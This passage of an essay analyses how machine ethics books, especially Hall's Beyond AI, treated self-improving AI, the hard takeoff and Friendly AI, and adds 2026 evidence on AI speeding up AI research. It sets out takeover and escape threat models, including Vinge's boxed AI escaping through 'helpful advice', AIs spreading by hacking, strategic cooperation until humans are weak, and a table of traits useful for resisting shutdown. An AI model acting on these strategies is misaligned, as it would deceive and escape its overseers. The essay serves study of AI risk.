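# How machine ethics books treated superintelligence and the singularity

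## Machine ethics, Friendly AI and the four books

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. The field developed in the 2000s between computer science and philosophy, and most of its work concerns machines that exist or soon will. For example, a robot might remind an elderly woman to take her tablets, and she might refuse. The robot could let it go, ask again in an hour or call her doctor, and each option strikes a different balance between her health and her autonomy. The robot's programmers decide that balance, knowingly or not.

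Wendell Wallach, a writer on technology and ethics, and the philosopher Colin Allen call a machine that can make moral decisions to some degree an artificial moral agent (AMA). A full moral agent can do right or wrong, and few people would say that of the tablet robot. Wallach and Allen use a lower standard, functional morality, which is the ability to assess and respond to moral considerations without full moral agency. Engineers can aim for it top-down, by building in an ethical theory or a set of rules ("accept a refusal unless the missed dose is dangerous"), or bottom-up, by letting moral behaviour develop through learning or evolution. Whether the robot is a moral patient, a being that others can treat rightly or wrongly, is a separate question. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

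Four books published between 2007 and 2015 dealt with the morality of machines or the control of technology: J. Storrs Hall's *Beyond AI*, Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, David Gunkel's *The Machine Question* and Wallach's *A Dangerous Master*. Hall, Wallach, Allen and Gunkel also had to decide how to treat the older, more dramatic idea that an AI might improve itself until no human could control it.

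### The idea of a machine that improves itself

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) records. I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime colleague of Turing's, described how this could happen in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he argued, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

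Three years later, Good (1965) condensed this to a few lines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this runaway growth an "intelligence explosion". Later writers use "recursive self-improvement" for an AI improving its own design, with each version better at making the next, and "superintelligence" for an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

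Good opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He adds that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The literature on Friendly AI is an attempt to meet this condition, which Good mentions in half a sentence.

The argument is valid as far as it goes, but an intelligence explosion also requires the gains to hold up from one round to the next. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, ability grows without limit. If the gain halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, ability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Knowing that a machine is better than humans at design is not enough to determine which case applies. Good came close to this point in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but called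 it "odds on" that it does not.

In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that it would arrive within the twentieth century. Both dates had passed without it by the time the first of the four books appeared. That is a fair reason to distrust forecasts of this kind, but it doesn't affect the argument, which is about what happens *if* someone builds the machine.

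The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known name, the singularity, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993) reprints Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complains that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". He reasons that progress will speed up once greater-than-human minds drive it, and that it may well include making still greater minds in even less time. He compares the change to the arrival of humans, who can solve problems in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can. The singularity is the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for humans to follow or control. Vinge expected it within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

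He also allowed that it might never come. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers think, 1993 hardware fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up".

Of Vinge's arguments, the one against control matters most for machine ethics. One way to control the machine is to lock it up and use only its answers. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. In one week of their time, the prisoner would have some 19,000 years to think of "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. The other way is the top-down approach of building rules into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's stories, where fixed laws forbid robots to harm people. Vinge objects that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less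 able, so competition would favour whoever left them out. The same objection would apply to the tablet robot if a pushier model sold better. One gap in the prison argument is that Vinge takes for granted that the prisoner wants to get out.

### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, built his proposal on that gap. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute (SIAI), which he and others founded in 2000 to work on the problem, and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applies the term Friendly AI to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He requires that their actions benefit people and do not harm them, whether the systems have just reached that stage or gone far beyond it. So a Friendly AI has goals that are good for humans and stay good as it improves itself.

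Yudkowsky argues that designers of Friendly AI should be conservative in the way engineers are. A cautious bridge-builder plans for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks, whereas a cautious forecaster assumes that AI will improve slowly and with human help. Like the bridge-builder, designers should plan for the demanding case, a hard takeoff in which AI jumps suddenly from roughly human to vastly superhuman. In his glossary this takes days or hours, and in a table elsewhere in the same work it takes weeks or hours. An AI that stays Friendly with enormous power would probably do well in charge of a city's traffic lights, but doing well with traffic lights would not show that an AI could be trusted with such power. He also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, which is a separate and much more contestable claim.

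Yudkowsky supports the planning rule with a rough calculation. A traffic-control AI is responsible for a few million lives, and a superintelligent AI for billions, plus the whole future. By strict arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligent AI should therefore weigh as much as the certainty of a traffic-control AI. Yudkowsky says he does not calculate this strictly and wants to make only the qualitative point that stakes count alongside probabilities. This is a good argument against people who dismiss superintelligence merely as unlikely, but a weaker one against people who doubt that useful work on it is possible yet.

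Yudkowsky's central claim about how a self-improving system could lose good goals is that "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI." Such a system has full access to its own source code, and each part of its design survives repeated rewriting only if the system, judging by its present goals, sees a reason to keep it. If a programmer inserts code that makes the AI believe the sky is green and ignore all evidence to the contrary, a young AI will believe it, but a mature one, able to examine its own beliefs, will find the anomaly and remove it. A moral rule imposed from outside is just as vulnerable, and adding further rules to protect it only sets the programmers against every gain in the AI's intelligence.

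Yudkowsky draws hope from the same reasoning. An AI that already has Friendly goals will expect unfriendly changes to those goals to lead to unfriendly events, so it will not want to make them. Greater intelligence then makes it safer, but only if it is Friendly before it starts editing itself and correctly predicts what each edit will do. He concedes that an error in deciding how to change the goal system could lead to catastrophe.

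An AI's goals can also be wrong from the start. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, which turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone. He doubts that this would happen through oversight, because a system clever enough to do it would also notice the objection, and smaller blunders would have shown up in the laboratory first. The serious danger is that a programmer makes the proof the AI's final goal. The programmer wants the proof for the sake of other things, such as having somebody to read it, and the AI's goal would leave those out.

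He also counts preserving an AI's present goals among the tendencies designers should avoid, since the programmers may have made moral mistakes that a good AI should be able to correct. He therefore puts little trust in lists of prohibitions. Getting a particular decision right, or building an AI that can learn what is right, resembles other AI problems, but he thinks the problem specific to Friendly AI is building one that *wants* to learn. He was reasoning from a design on paper and had no working system to test his ideas on.

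*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, later put the worry in terms closer to moral philosophy. An ordinary care robot told to minimise human suffering may offer painkillers too often. A machine with the same ethical theory, but powerful enough to do whatever served that theory best, would probably find a way to kill everybody painlessly, they argue, since without humans there is no human suffering.

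### Kurzweil's happier version

Many readers of the four books associated the word "singularity" with Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, dates it to 2045 and expects the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He also expects machines to have access to their own design, and his *So what is the singularity?* describes an accelerating cycle of redesign. But he thinks people and machines will merge, so that most "human" intelligence becomes nonbiological and only *unenhanced* humans fall behind. On this picture, how to control the machines matters much less, because they are part of us. Yudkowsky's question remains, since someone still has to choose the goals of whatever people merge with.

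Kurzweil bases his date on exponential curves in information technology, and Vinge bases his on the growth of computer hardware. Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, likewise introduces the singularity as something enthusiasts extrapolate from the doubling of computing power every 18 months. This description fits those forecasts but not Good's argument, which doesn't rely on such trends and so isn't affected by objections to them.

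### Two literatures and four books

Researchers in machine ethics and Friendly AI both study how to make a machine behave well, but they assume very different machines. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) observe that machine ethicists typically have in mind agents somewhere between today's systems and humans, which designers improve step by step in a society of human agents. They write that these assumptions suit the near future and make the problem much simpler, but need not hold for machines at or above human level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* likewise has separate sections for machine ethics and superintelligence. Boyles (2018) tries to join the two topics in *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents*, which discusses artificial moral agents as a way of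 preserving human values through a singularity.

The four books come from different corners of this territory.

| Book | Author | Author's background | Purpose | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond AI* (2007) | J. Storrs Hall | Computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher | To explain where AI came from and where it is going, and why machines need a conscience | General readers curious about AI |
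| *Moral Machines* (2009) | Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen | Writer and consultant on technology ethics; philosopher of cognitive science | To work out how engineers could build artificial moral agents | Engineers, philosophers and interested lay readers |
| *The Machine Question* (2012) | David Gunkel | Philosopher of communication and technology | To ask whether machines can be moral agents or moral patients, and to question those categories | Philosophers and scholars of technology |
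| *A Dangerous Master* (2015) | Wendell Wallach | As above | To show how societies can keep control of emerging technologies | The general public and policymakers |

### Telling the treatments apart

An author can respond to the idea of runaway AI in roughly three ways. Taking it seriously means treating it as a claim that might be true and working out whether it is. An author can do this and still reject the claim, so Hall's argument against a hard takeoff doesn't disqualify him. Deferring it means accepting that it may matter one day but setting it aside as too speculative for now. Absorbing it means holding that the real part of the worry is the ordinary problem of building trustworthy machines, so that work on the tablet robot is already work on superintelligence.

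Three plain tests help to tell these apart. They are this reference's own, and none of the four authors proposed them.

The easiest measure to check is space, meaning how many pages the author gives the idea and whether those pages are in the main argument or at the back. It is also the crudest, because a chapter can be all anecdote, and a survey of emerging technologies has more reason to mention superintelligence than a treatise on moral standing does.

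A better test is whether the author argues with the idea on its merits. An author could do this by arguing that the gains from self-improvement would shrink, or that a Friendly AI could not foresee the effects of its changes to itself. Reporting that some technologists believe in a singularity, or that they keep pushing back their predicted dates, is not enough.

A book's recommendations also help show how it treated self-improving AI. If removing every passage on the subject would change none of the author's advice, the idea was probably either deferred or absorbed, and the author's stated reasons should show which. An author who examines the idea carefully and finds it false will also leave the advice unchanged, so that case has to be judged by the quality of the argument.

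## Beyond AI on whether an AI could improve itself overnight

In *Beyond AI*, Hall argues that a machine could improve itself without limit, but not overnight. The first claim is the subject of chapter 7, which Hall (2007) reworked as a journal article, *Self-improving AI*.

Hall begins with half a century of failed attempts. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which set out the founding agenda of AI, listed self-improvement among the problems to study, and researchers went on to build many programs meant to learn in an open-ended way. All of them stalled, including the best known, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which seemed to work well at first. Many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself indefinitely, and they called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Animals seem to support their view. Chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI however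 long they work on it, and individual humans don't experience runaway self-improvement either.

Hall argues that a single scientist has a limited memory, gets set in her ways and dies, but the scientific community has no obvious limit on what it can learn. He reasons that if engineers can build a machine as clever as a human, they can build one that does what a whole community of scientists does. This comparison is also his main reason for expecting self-improvement to start slowly. He thinks the average human mind may fall just short of what unlimited self-improvement takes, so AIs would first have to reach the level of research scientists, and there would have to be a community of them.

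### Diahuman, epihuman, hyperhuman

Hall took his names for the stages in between from Greek prepositions. In chapter 15, *Kinds of Minds*, he calls AI *hypohuman* while its abilities are below ours and *diahuman* while they are crossing the human range. He avoids "human-equivalent" because a machine can be far better than people at chess and still be unable to read. In 2007 he thought AI was just entering the diahuman phase.

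*Epihuman* AI is just beyond the most capable individuals. Hall's model is the ten smartest people you know, without their egos, each copied a hundred times, with all thousand working on one project. A *hyperhuman* AI is a thousand epihuman AIs tightly integrated, and it would match the output of the whole human race. This last stage is roughly what other writers mean by superintelligence.

Hall also coined the term "autogenous", which he uses for two different abilities. In chapter 15 it describes a kind of learning in which AIs, late in the diahuman phase, will decide for themselves what they need to learn, as the brightest humans do. In chapter 20 he also uses it for AIs that rewrite themselves. An AI could have the first ability without the second. The difference matters for his forecast, which he counts from the arrival of the first autogenous AIs.

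### The case against a hard takeoff

Chapter 20 of *Beyond AI*, "The Age of Virtuous Machines," argues against the extreme form of the hard takeoff, in which an AI without a conscience takes over the world. The AI might become powerful enough to do so by rapidly improving itself, or its makers might develop it slowly and in secret, as in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*.

Either version needs hardware, and Hall estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers in the world could run a diahuman AI. Their owners had spent millions of dollars on them for other work, and a whole machine devoted to AI would only approximate normal human intelligence. Anything much cleverer would need a major project to build a computer for it.

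Hall accepted that a well-designed AI might be a better programmer than a human of similar ability, but in 2007 automatic programming was one of the least developed branches of AI. He therefore expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not computer science researchers or even programmers".

Beyond AI also argues that minds take time to mature. Humans need years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field, even though their brains have the processing power of a supercomputer. Scientists need time to develop a theory of mind, and engineers need more time to turn it into working programs. Early versions would be slow and full of bugs.

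Even if all this is done and an AI computer scientist exists, Hall says it "will simply add one more scientist to the existing field", which is already working on better AI. He expects AIs to speed up progress noticeably only when those working on the problem rival the whole human AI community. Before that, he thinks, the field will speed up because a breakthrough will attract money and talent.

Of the four steps, this one is the most interesting because it would hold even if the hardware and software existed. Suppose N human researchers work on AI and AI systems contribute as much as A more. If every researcher's effort counts equally and progress is proportional to effort, the field moves 1 + A/N times as fast as before.

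In *Kinds of Minds*, Hall puts N, the number of first-rate people working on the core questions of AI, at about a thousand. One AI scientist then gives a speed-up of 1.001, which saves less than nine hours a year. A hundred give 1.1, and it takes a thousand (A = N) to reach 2.

| Stage | Hall's description | A | Speed-up with N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diahuman | About one human scientist | 1 | 1.001 |
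| Epihuman | A thousand very bright people on one project | 1,000 | 2 |
| Hyperhuman | A thousand epihuman AIs, tightly integrated | 1,000,000 | 1,001 |

The middle row matches Hall's remark that an epihuman AI could probably improve itself about as fast as the whole field was improving AI. The bottom row is far too generous because researchers get in one another's way, good ideas become harder to find, and some of the work may still need people. If humans must do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the field can't go more than ten times as fast, however large A becomes.

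### What if copies are cheap?

The formula supports Hall only if A starts at about one and grows slowly. That is a safe assumption with human scientists, because each new one takes some thirty years to raise and train. But anyone who has an AI scientist can copy it, so whether the assumption still holds depends mainly on what a copy costs to run.

Hall's hardware step makes copies very expensive. If only ten machines on Earth can run a human-level AI, A is at most 10 and the speed-up at most 1.01. His own figures suggest that copies would not stay so expensive. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), published a year before the book, Hall estimated the computing power equivalent to a human at between 10 and 10,000 teraops (trillions of operations per second), and projected that a million dollars would buy 1,000 teraops in 2010 and a million teraops in 2020. On the low estimate, enough hardware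 for a thousand AI scientists would cost $10 million in 2010 and $10,000 in 2020. On the high estimate, it would cost $10 billion in 2010 and $10 million in 2020.

This means the steps of his argument weaken each other. The longer the software takes, the cheaper the hardware will be when the software is ready, and the larger A can be on the first day. The step about growing up has a similar weakness. The first AI scientist may well need ten years to become an expert, but making a second from it takes only as long as copying a file. Later in the same chapter, Hall himself expects AIs to reproduce by copying the program and to inherit what other AIs have learned.

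His partial answer is economic. In *Kinds of Minds* he points out that an AI improving itself is not earning money, so its owner must decide, like any business, how much to reinvest. This would hold back an owner who needed the income, but not a government or a rich company that thought the result was worth the lost income.

Hall discusses two exceptions to his case, both involving cheap computing. One is that criminals might run an AI on a botnet, a network of hijacked PCs. He calculates that the entire internet has the processing power of 10,000 human brains using the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, but only ten using Kurzweil's. He doubts that any botnet could gather even a fraction of 1 per cent of that, which would be less than 100 brains on Moravec's estimate or a tenth of one on Kurzweil's. He leans towards the lower figure because the connections between the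 PCs are slow. The developers would also have to fight security experts for control of the PCs while trying to make the AI work, so he thinks botnet AIs will come eventually but are unlikely to come first.

The other, more serious exception is that a mind may need far less computing than most estimates suggest, as Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought. Hall compares birds, which are immensely complicated, with aeroplanes, which fly with far fewer moving parts. If a researcher found a similarly simple, general learning algorithm with strong feedback, almost any university or company would already have a computer able to run it, at much less than the cost of employing a person. In that case A could jump past N very quickly.

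Hall replies that Minsky is probably closer to the truth than most AI researchers recognise, but that an AI capable of runaway improvement will also need large amounts of computationally intensive search. He calls this "my own intuition" and gives no argument for it, yet the case against an overnight takeoff depends on it more than on anything he says about truck drivers.

Hall concludes that "a full decade" will most likely pass between the first general autogenous AIs and the time they are significantly more capable than humans. He doesn't show how he gets the number, but the formula gives something close to it. He expected computers of a given cost to become a thousand times faster in ten years. One AI scientist, moved each year to a new machine of the same price, would therefore do the work of about 32 people after five years and 1,000 after ten. With N at 1,000, the speed-up would be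 1.03 after five years and 2 after ten. Someone who could afford a thousand machines at the start would not have to wait the ten years.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the argument over one project

Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff starts at the weakest point of Hall's. In an abstract for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's colleague Anna Salamon (2011) argues that digital minds can multiply by copying until they fill the available hardware, either because their owners buy more computers or by other means such as hacking. Owners stop buying only when one more AI would earn less than its computing costs. Developers can also edit AIs and test variants much faster than anyone can train a better scientist. Recursive self-improvement adds to these advantages.

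In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it plans to work in secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. He argued that nearly all tools improve through trade with the rest of the economy, so one closed project rarely outpaces everyone else combined. This is Hall's "one more scientist" argument applied to a firm.

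Yudkowsky replied that earlier progress was different in kind, because people improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years while their brains stayed much the same. An AI that redesigns itself also changes the designer, so each gain helps produce the next. Some readers objected that engineers had used computers to design better computers for decades without catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the claim that the feedback loop is new, though humans still did much of the thinking in it.

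Hall strongly agreed with Hanson about the single project. In a review titled *Beyond AI*, the blogger Peter (2007) quotes him as calling it "ludicrous" that one AI could take over the world by its own efforts. Peter accepts that some imagined takeoffs are improbably fast, but he thinks Hall dismissed the wider danger thoughtlessly. If AIs improve at different rates for long enough, one could end up far ahead without any overnight jump. His example is the Neanderthals, who disappeared after thousands of years of contact with modern humans. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) warn that people underestimate how likely an outcome is when it can come about in many different ways, and they think an intelligence explosion is such an outcome. Hall rules out the routes he can think of, with two exceptions, but his argument doesn't cover routes he didn't think of.

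Hall treats the takeoff as a claim that might be true and gives reasons, whatever their weaknesses, for thinking it false. He had also shown some alarm about it in *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), an essay for the magazine The Futurist. There he thought runaway AI might be the first of the big technological problems to hit, because it didn't have to wait for advanced nanotechnology, and he expected that programs able to learn for themselves could easily arrive within a decade.

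### Secretaries, truck drivers and programmers

Hall's forecast about jobs is the easiest to check, and he was wrong about programmers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality.

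Hall had extrapolated from a field that had been stuck since the 1980s. He notes in *Self-improving AI* that a colleague told him a program can't understand a short description of what its user wants without arbitrary knowledge of the real world. That was a reasonable diagnosis, but today's models absorb much of that knowledge from text. Computers can also test code, and economists expect AI to speed up research most where results are easy to check. The mistake matters to Hall's larger argument because, if AI had learned to do the work of secretaries and drivers first, people would have had years of experience with human-level AI before using it to develop AI. Instead, they began using AI to develop AI early.

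The evidence on research is more mixed than the evidence on programming. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a real-world gain, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

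In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. That is $22.50 an hour for each agent, which is the closest figure here to a price for one of Hall's copies and far below the cost of a dedicated supercomputer. However, humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models at production scale.

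Choosing what to work on is still AI's weak point. Anthropic asked Claude models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. A separate Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's 64 per cent of the time. But in a comparison set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's later announcement, in September 2026, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that "leads" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. That was the figure for August, up from below 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per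 cent of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

To get these numbers, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded the degree of automation. The measurement isn't independent, because Anthropic used its own AI to grade its own AI, but the rise within six months is large enough that it probably isn't all grading error.

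Hall did better at predicting what would speed the field up first. He expected more money and people, and the field got both. The economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors collect estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025 and that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. As N grows, it also takes more AI to match the human effort.

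### Does the loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by asking whether progress would keep accelerating if staff, computing power and every other outside input stopped growing. If it would, they call the acceleration self-sustaining.

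Their basic model starts with algorithms becoming 1 per cent more efficient, so that training an AI of given ability takes 1 per cent less computing. This affects the next improvements in two ways. Researchers have more knowledge to build on, though they may also have used up the easy ideas, and the better AI that results can help with the research. Growth speeds up by itself if the two effects together make new improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster, and slows down if they add up to less. With made-up numbers, 0.5 from knowledge and 0.3 from AI gives 0.8, so growth slows. If AI contributes 0.7 instead, the total is 1.2, which is a takeoff for as long as those numbers hold.

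Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They find that the loop would sustain itself only if each one-point rise made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual return since the launch of coding agents is about 9 per cent. At that rate, each round of gains produces another about 60 per cent as large, so the total reaches two and a half times the initial gain before the process dies out. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which tend to be too high. But they also find ample evidence that the return has been rising, and they don't rule out its reaching 15 per cent in the near future.

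They also give reasons why it might stall, several of which resemble Hall's. AI may lack the taste to choose good experiments, and experiments need computers as well as scientists. By one estimate they cite, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Ten thousand copies of an AI scientist would be of little use if they had to share one machine for their experiments. This is a stronger version of Hall's hardware argument, because it holds even when running the AI itself takes little computing power. The loop could also accelerate only on narrow, easily checked tasks, such as making algorithms faster, without a matching gain in broader abilities.

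The newest evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It investigated Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause it. The models behind the acceleration are unreleased, which makes Anthropic slightly more like UberTool than Hanson might have expected, although the company still sells its other models and has close competitors.

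Staff using the best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were accurate, and productivity turned directly into progress, the models should have improved far more than 1.9 times as fast. Some of the difference must come from exaggeration, and some probably comes from work that AI doesn't speed up. METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress, and it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. For now, human researchers direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant.

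If Anthropic is treated as a field of its own, a speed-up of 1.9 puts Hall's A/N at 0.9, or as low as about 0.45 if AI accounts for only just over half of the acceleration. Diminishing returns would make AI's true contribution larger. Hall expected "a really perceptible acceleration" only once AI effort began to rival the human community's. Anthropic seems to have roughly reached that point, with people still choosing the experiments.

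## Beyond AI on whether self-improving machines would stay moral

Hall expected self-improving AIs to take about a decade to move well past human ability, and he thought no single group would control events during that time. The outcome would depend on what sort of AIs people had built. Hall calls an AI without a conscience a "superhuman psychopath". By conscience he means both a moral sense that is part of the mind's design and an ethic that the mind inherits from a culture. It would be prudent not to build a machine without a conscience, but he thought somebody almost certainly would, probably within two decades.

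Hall expected AIs to have many different goals and no common rule like Asimov's laws. He argued that the armed forces that fund AI research don't want a machine that questions orders on moral grounds, and the companies that fund it want one that makes money. Most researchers were finding it hard enough to make machines intelligent at all, and they put off safeguards until they had succeeded.

An AI that starts with a conscience might also delete it during self-improvement or leave it out of its successors. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with good goals would see reason to keep them. Hall looked for a solution that would still let the machine's morals develop.

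### Why a machine can't test its values

Hall set out the problem most clearly in a December 2006 lecture, published as *Ethics for Machines*. He divides a mind into a world model, which predicts the results of each possible action, and a utility function, which scores those predictions. The machine takes the action that scores best. He admits that real minds are too complicated to work this way, but he thinks they approximate it. His 2011 book chapter, *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines*, starts from the same model.

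A machine can improve its world model by checking its predictions against what happens, but it can judge a new utility function only by the one it already has. Suppose the tablet robot scores outcomes by the number of doses its patient takes, and it considers a new function that also gives weight to her wishes. The new function would lead to fewer doses, so the robot rejects it.

Yudkowsky found some safety in this, but Hall worried more that the machine would be stuck with its original morality. He wrote that children start with a morality of "mine, mine, mine" and most grow out of it. He also quoted Vinge's doubt that a greatly expanded mind could feel much sympathy for what it once was. An AI might come to understand the world so differently that the concepts in its original morality no longer applied to anything.

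### Invariants

Hall trained as a mathematician, and his solution borrows the mathematical idea of an invariant, a property that stays the same while the thing that has it changes. If you keep adding 2 to an odd number, for example, it grows without limit but stays odd. Hall proposes finding good traits that would survive self-improvement in the same way, and building AIs with them from the start. The table combines the traits he lists in the book and the lecture. The last column, which is not Hall's, shows how an AI with bad goals could use each trait.

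| Trait | Why an AI would keep it, according to Hall | Use to an AI with bad goals |
|---|---|---|
| Love of knowledge | Knowledge helps with any goal | Better plans |
| Understanding of economics and game theory | An AI that grasps its value wouldn't count forgetting it as an improvement | Knowing when cheating pays |
| Provable trustworthiness | Others will cooperate with an AI that can guarantee its behaviour | Threats that people have to believe |
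| Long planning horizon | A chess program that looks too few moves ahead loses its queen | Patience until nobody can retaliate |
| Enlightened self-interest | Evolution reinforces it | A reason to resist shutdown |
| No violent emotions | An AI has better ways to make its promises credible | A cool head |

Provable trustworthiness is the most original of these. Hall thinks evolution gave people a thirst for revenge because attackers avoid victims who will pursue them no matter what. But once the wrong has been done, the pursuit takes a lot of effort and gains nothing. An AI could get the same credibility with less effort by publishing the source code of its utility function, so that others could read its goals. This works only for those who can read the code and check that the AI runs it, which other AIs might do more easily than people.

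As the last column suggests, these traits would survive because they are useful for almost any purpose, including a psychopath's. Some invariants may be unwelcome. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on harder and harder problems teaches it to persist, and that no company will train this out because easygoing AIs earn less. His example is an OpenAI model that worked around a fault in a security test and got the answer in a way the testers hadn't intended.

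Hall claims only that starting with the right invariants would be a strong first step toward good behaviour. He also needs to show that an AI with these traits would find it worthwhile to behave well, and most of his chapter is about this.

### Axelrod's cooperators

Hall relies mainly on tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between computer programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or cheats. Under the usual scoring, two cooperators get 3 points each and two cheaters get 1 each, but if one player cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single game, cheating scores higher whatever the other player does. Yet when higher-scoring programs had more descendants in the next round, cooperators took over.

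The reason is that the same players meet repeatedly. A program called tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move. Over ten games, two tit-for-tat players score 30 each and two constant cheaters score 10 each. When a cheater meets tit-for-tat, the cheater gets 14 and tit-for-tat gets 9. A lone tit-for-tat player does worse than the cheaters around it, but once about 6 per cent of the population plays tit-for-tat, those players do better on average than the cheaters.

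In the lecture, Hall calls the resulting pattern the "moral ladder". The strategy that succeeds in a population is often slightly nicer than its neighbours, and a strategy from much higher up the ladder would be "eaten alive" at the bottom. An AI that understood this would look for others a little nicer than average and form what he calls mutual admiration societies with them. It could track many more partners than a person can and in much more detail.

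The result depends on the number of games. If the players meet only twice, tit-for-tat never does better than constant cheating, however common tit-for-tat is. A much stronger player can keep the game short by cheating once and taking so much that its victim cannot respond. Yudkowsky had made this objection in 2001. He argued that alliances are useful as long as the other side has something one wants or can do one harm, and that even an AI whose ultimate goal was to exterminate humanity would discover this and behave well while humans were roughly its equals. Human friends also stay loyal when loyalty no longer benefits them, but he thinks an AI would do this only if its programmers gave it that disposition, and that giving it unconditional goodwill would be no harder.

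In a section headed "The Bad News", Hall concedes that the gaps in ability between AIs may be much larger than those between people, and that an AI that gets an early lead in acquiring resources may keep it. He says this could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. Peter thought the book's chapters on ethics would put most professional philosophers to shame, but he wrote in his review that large enough gaps in ability would make most of that discussion irrelevant.

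Hall's moral ladder might still work among powerful AIs, since they would have to get on with one another. But it doesn't explain why they would extend the arrangement to humans, who would be too weak to reward or punish them.

### Crime, wealth and long lives

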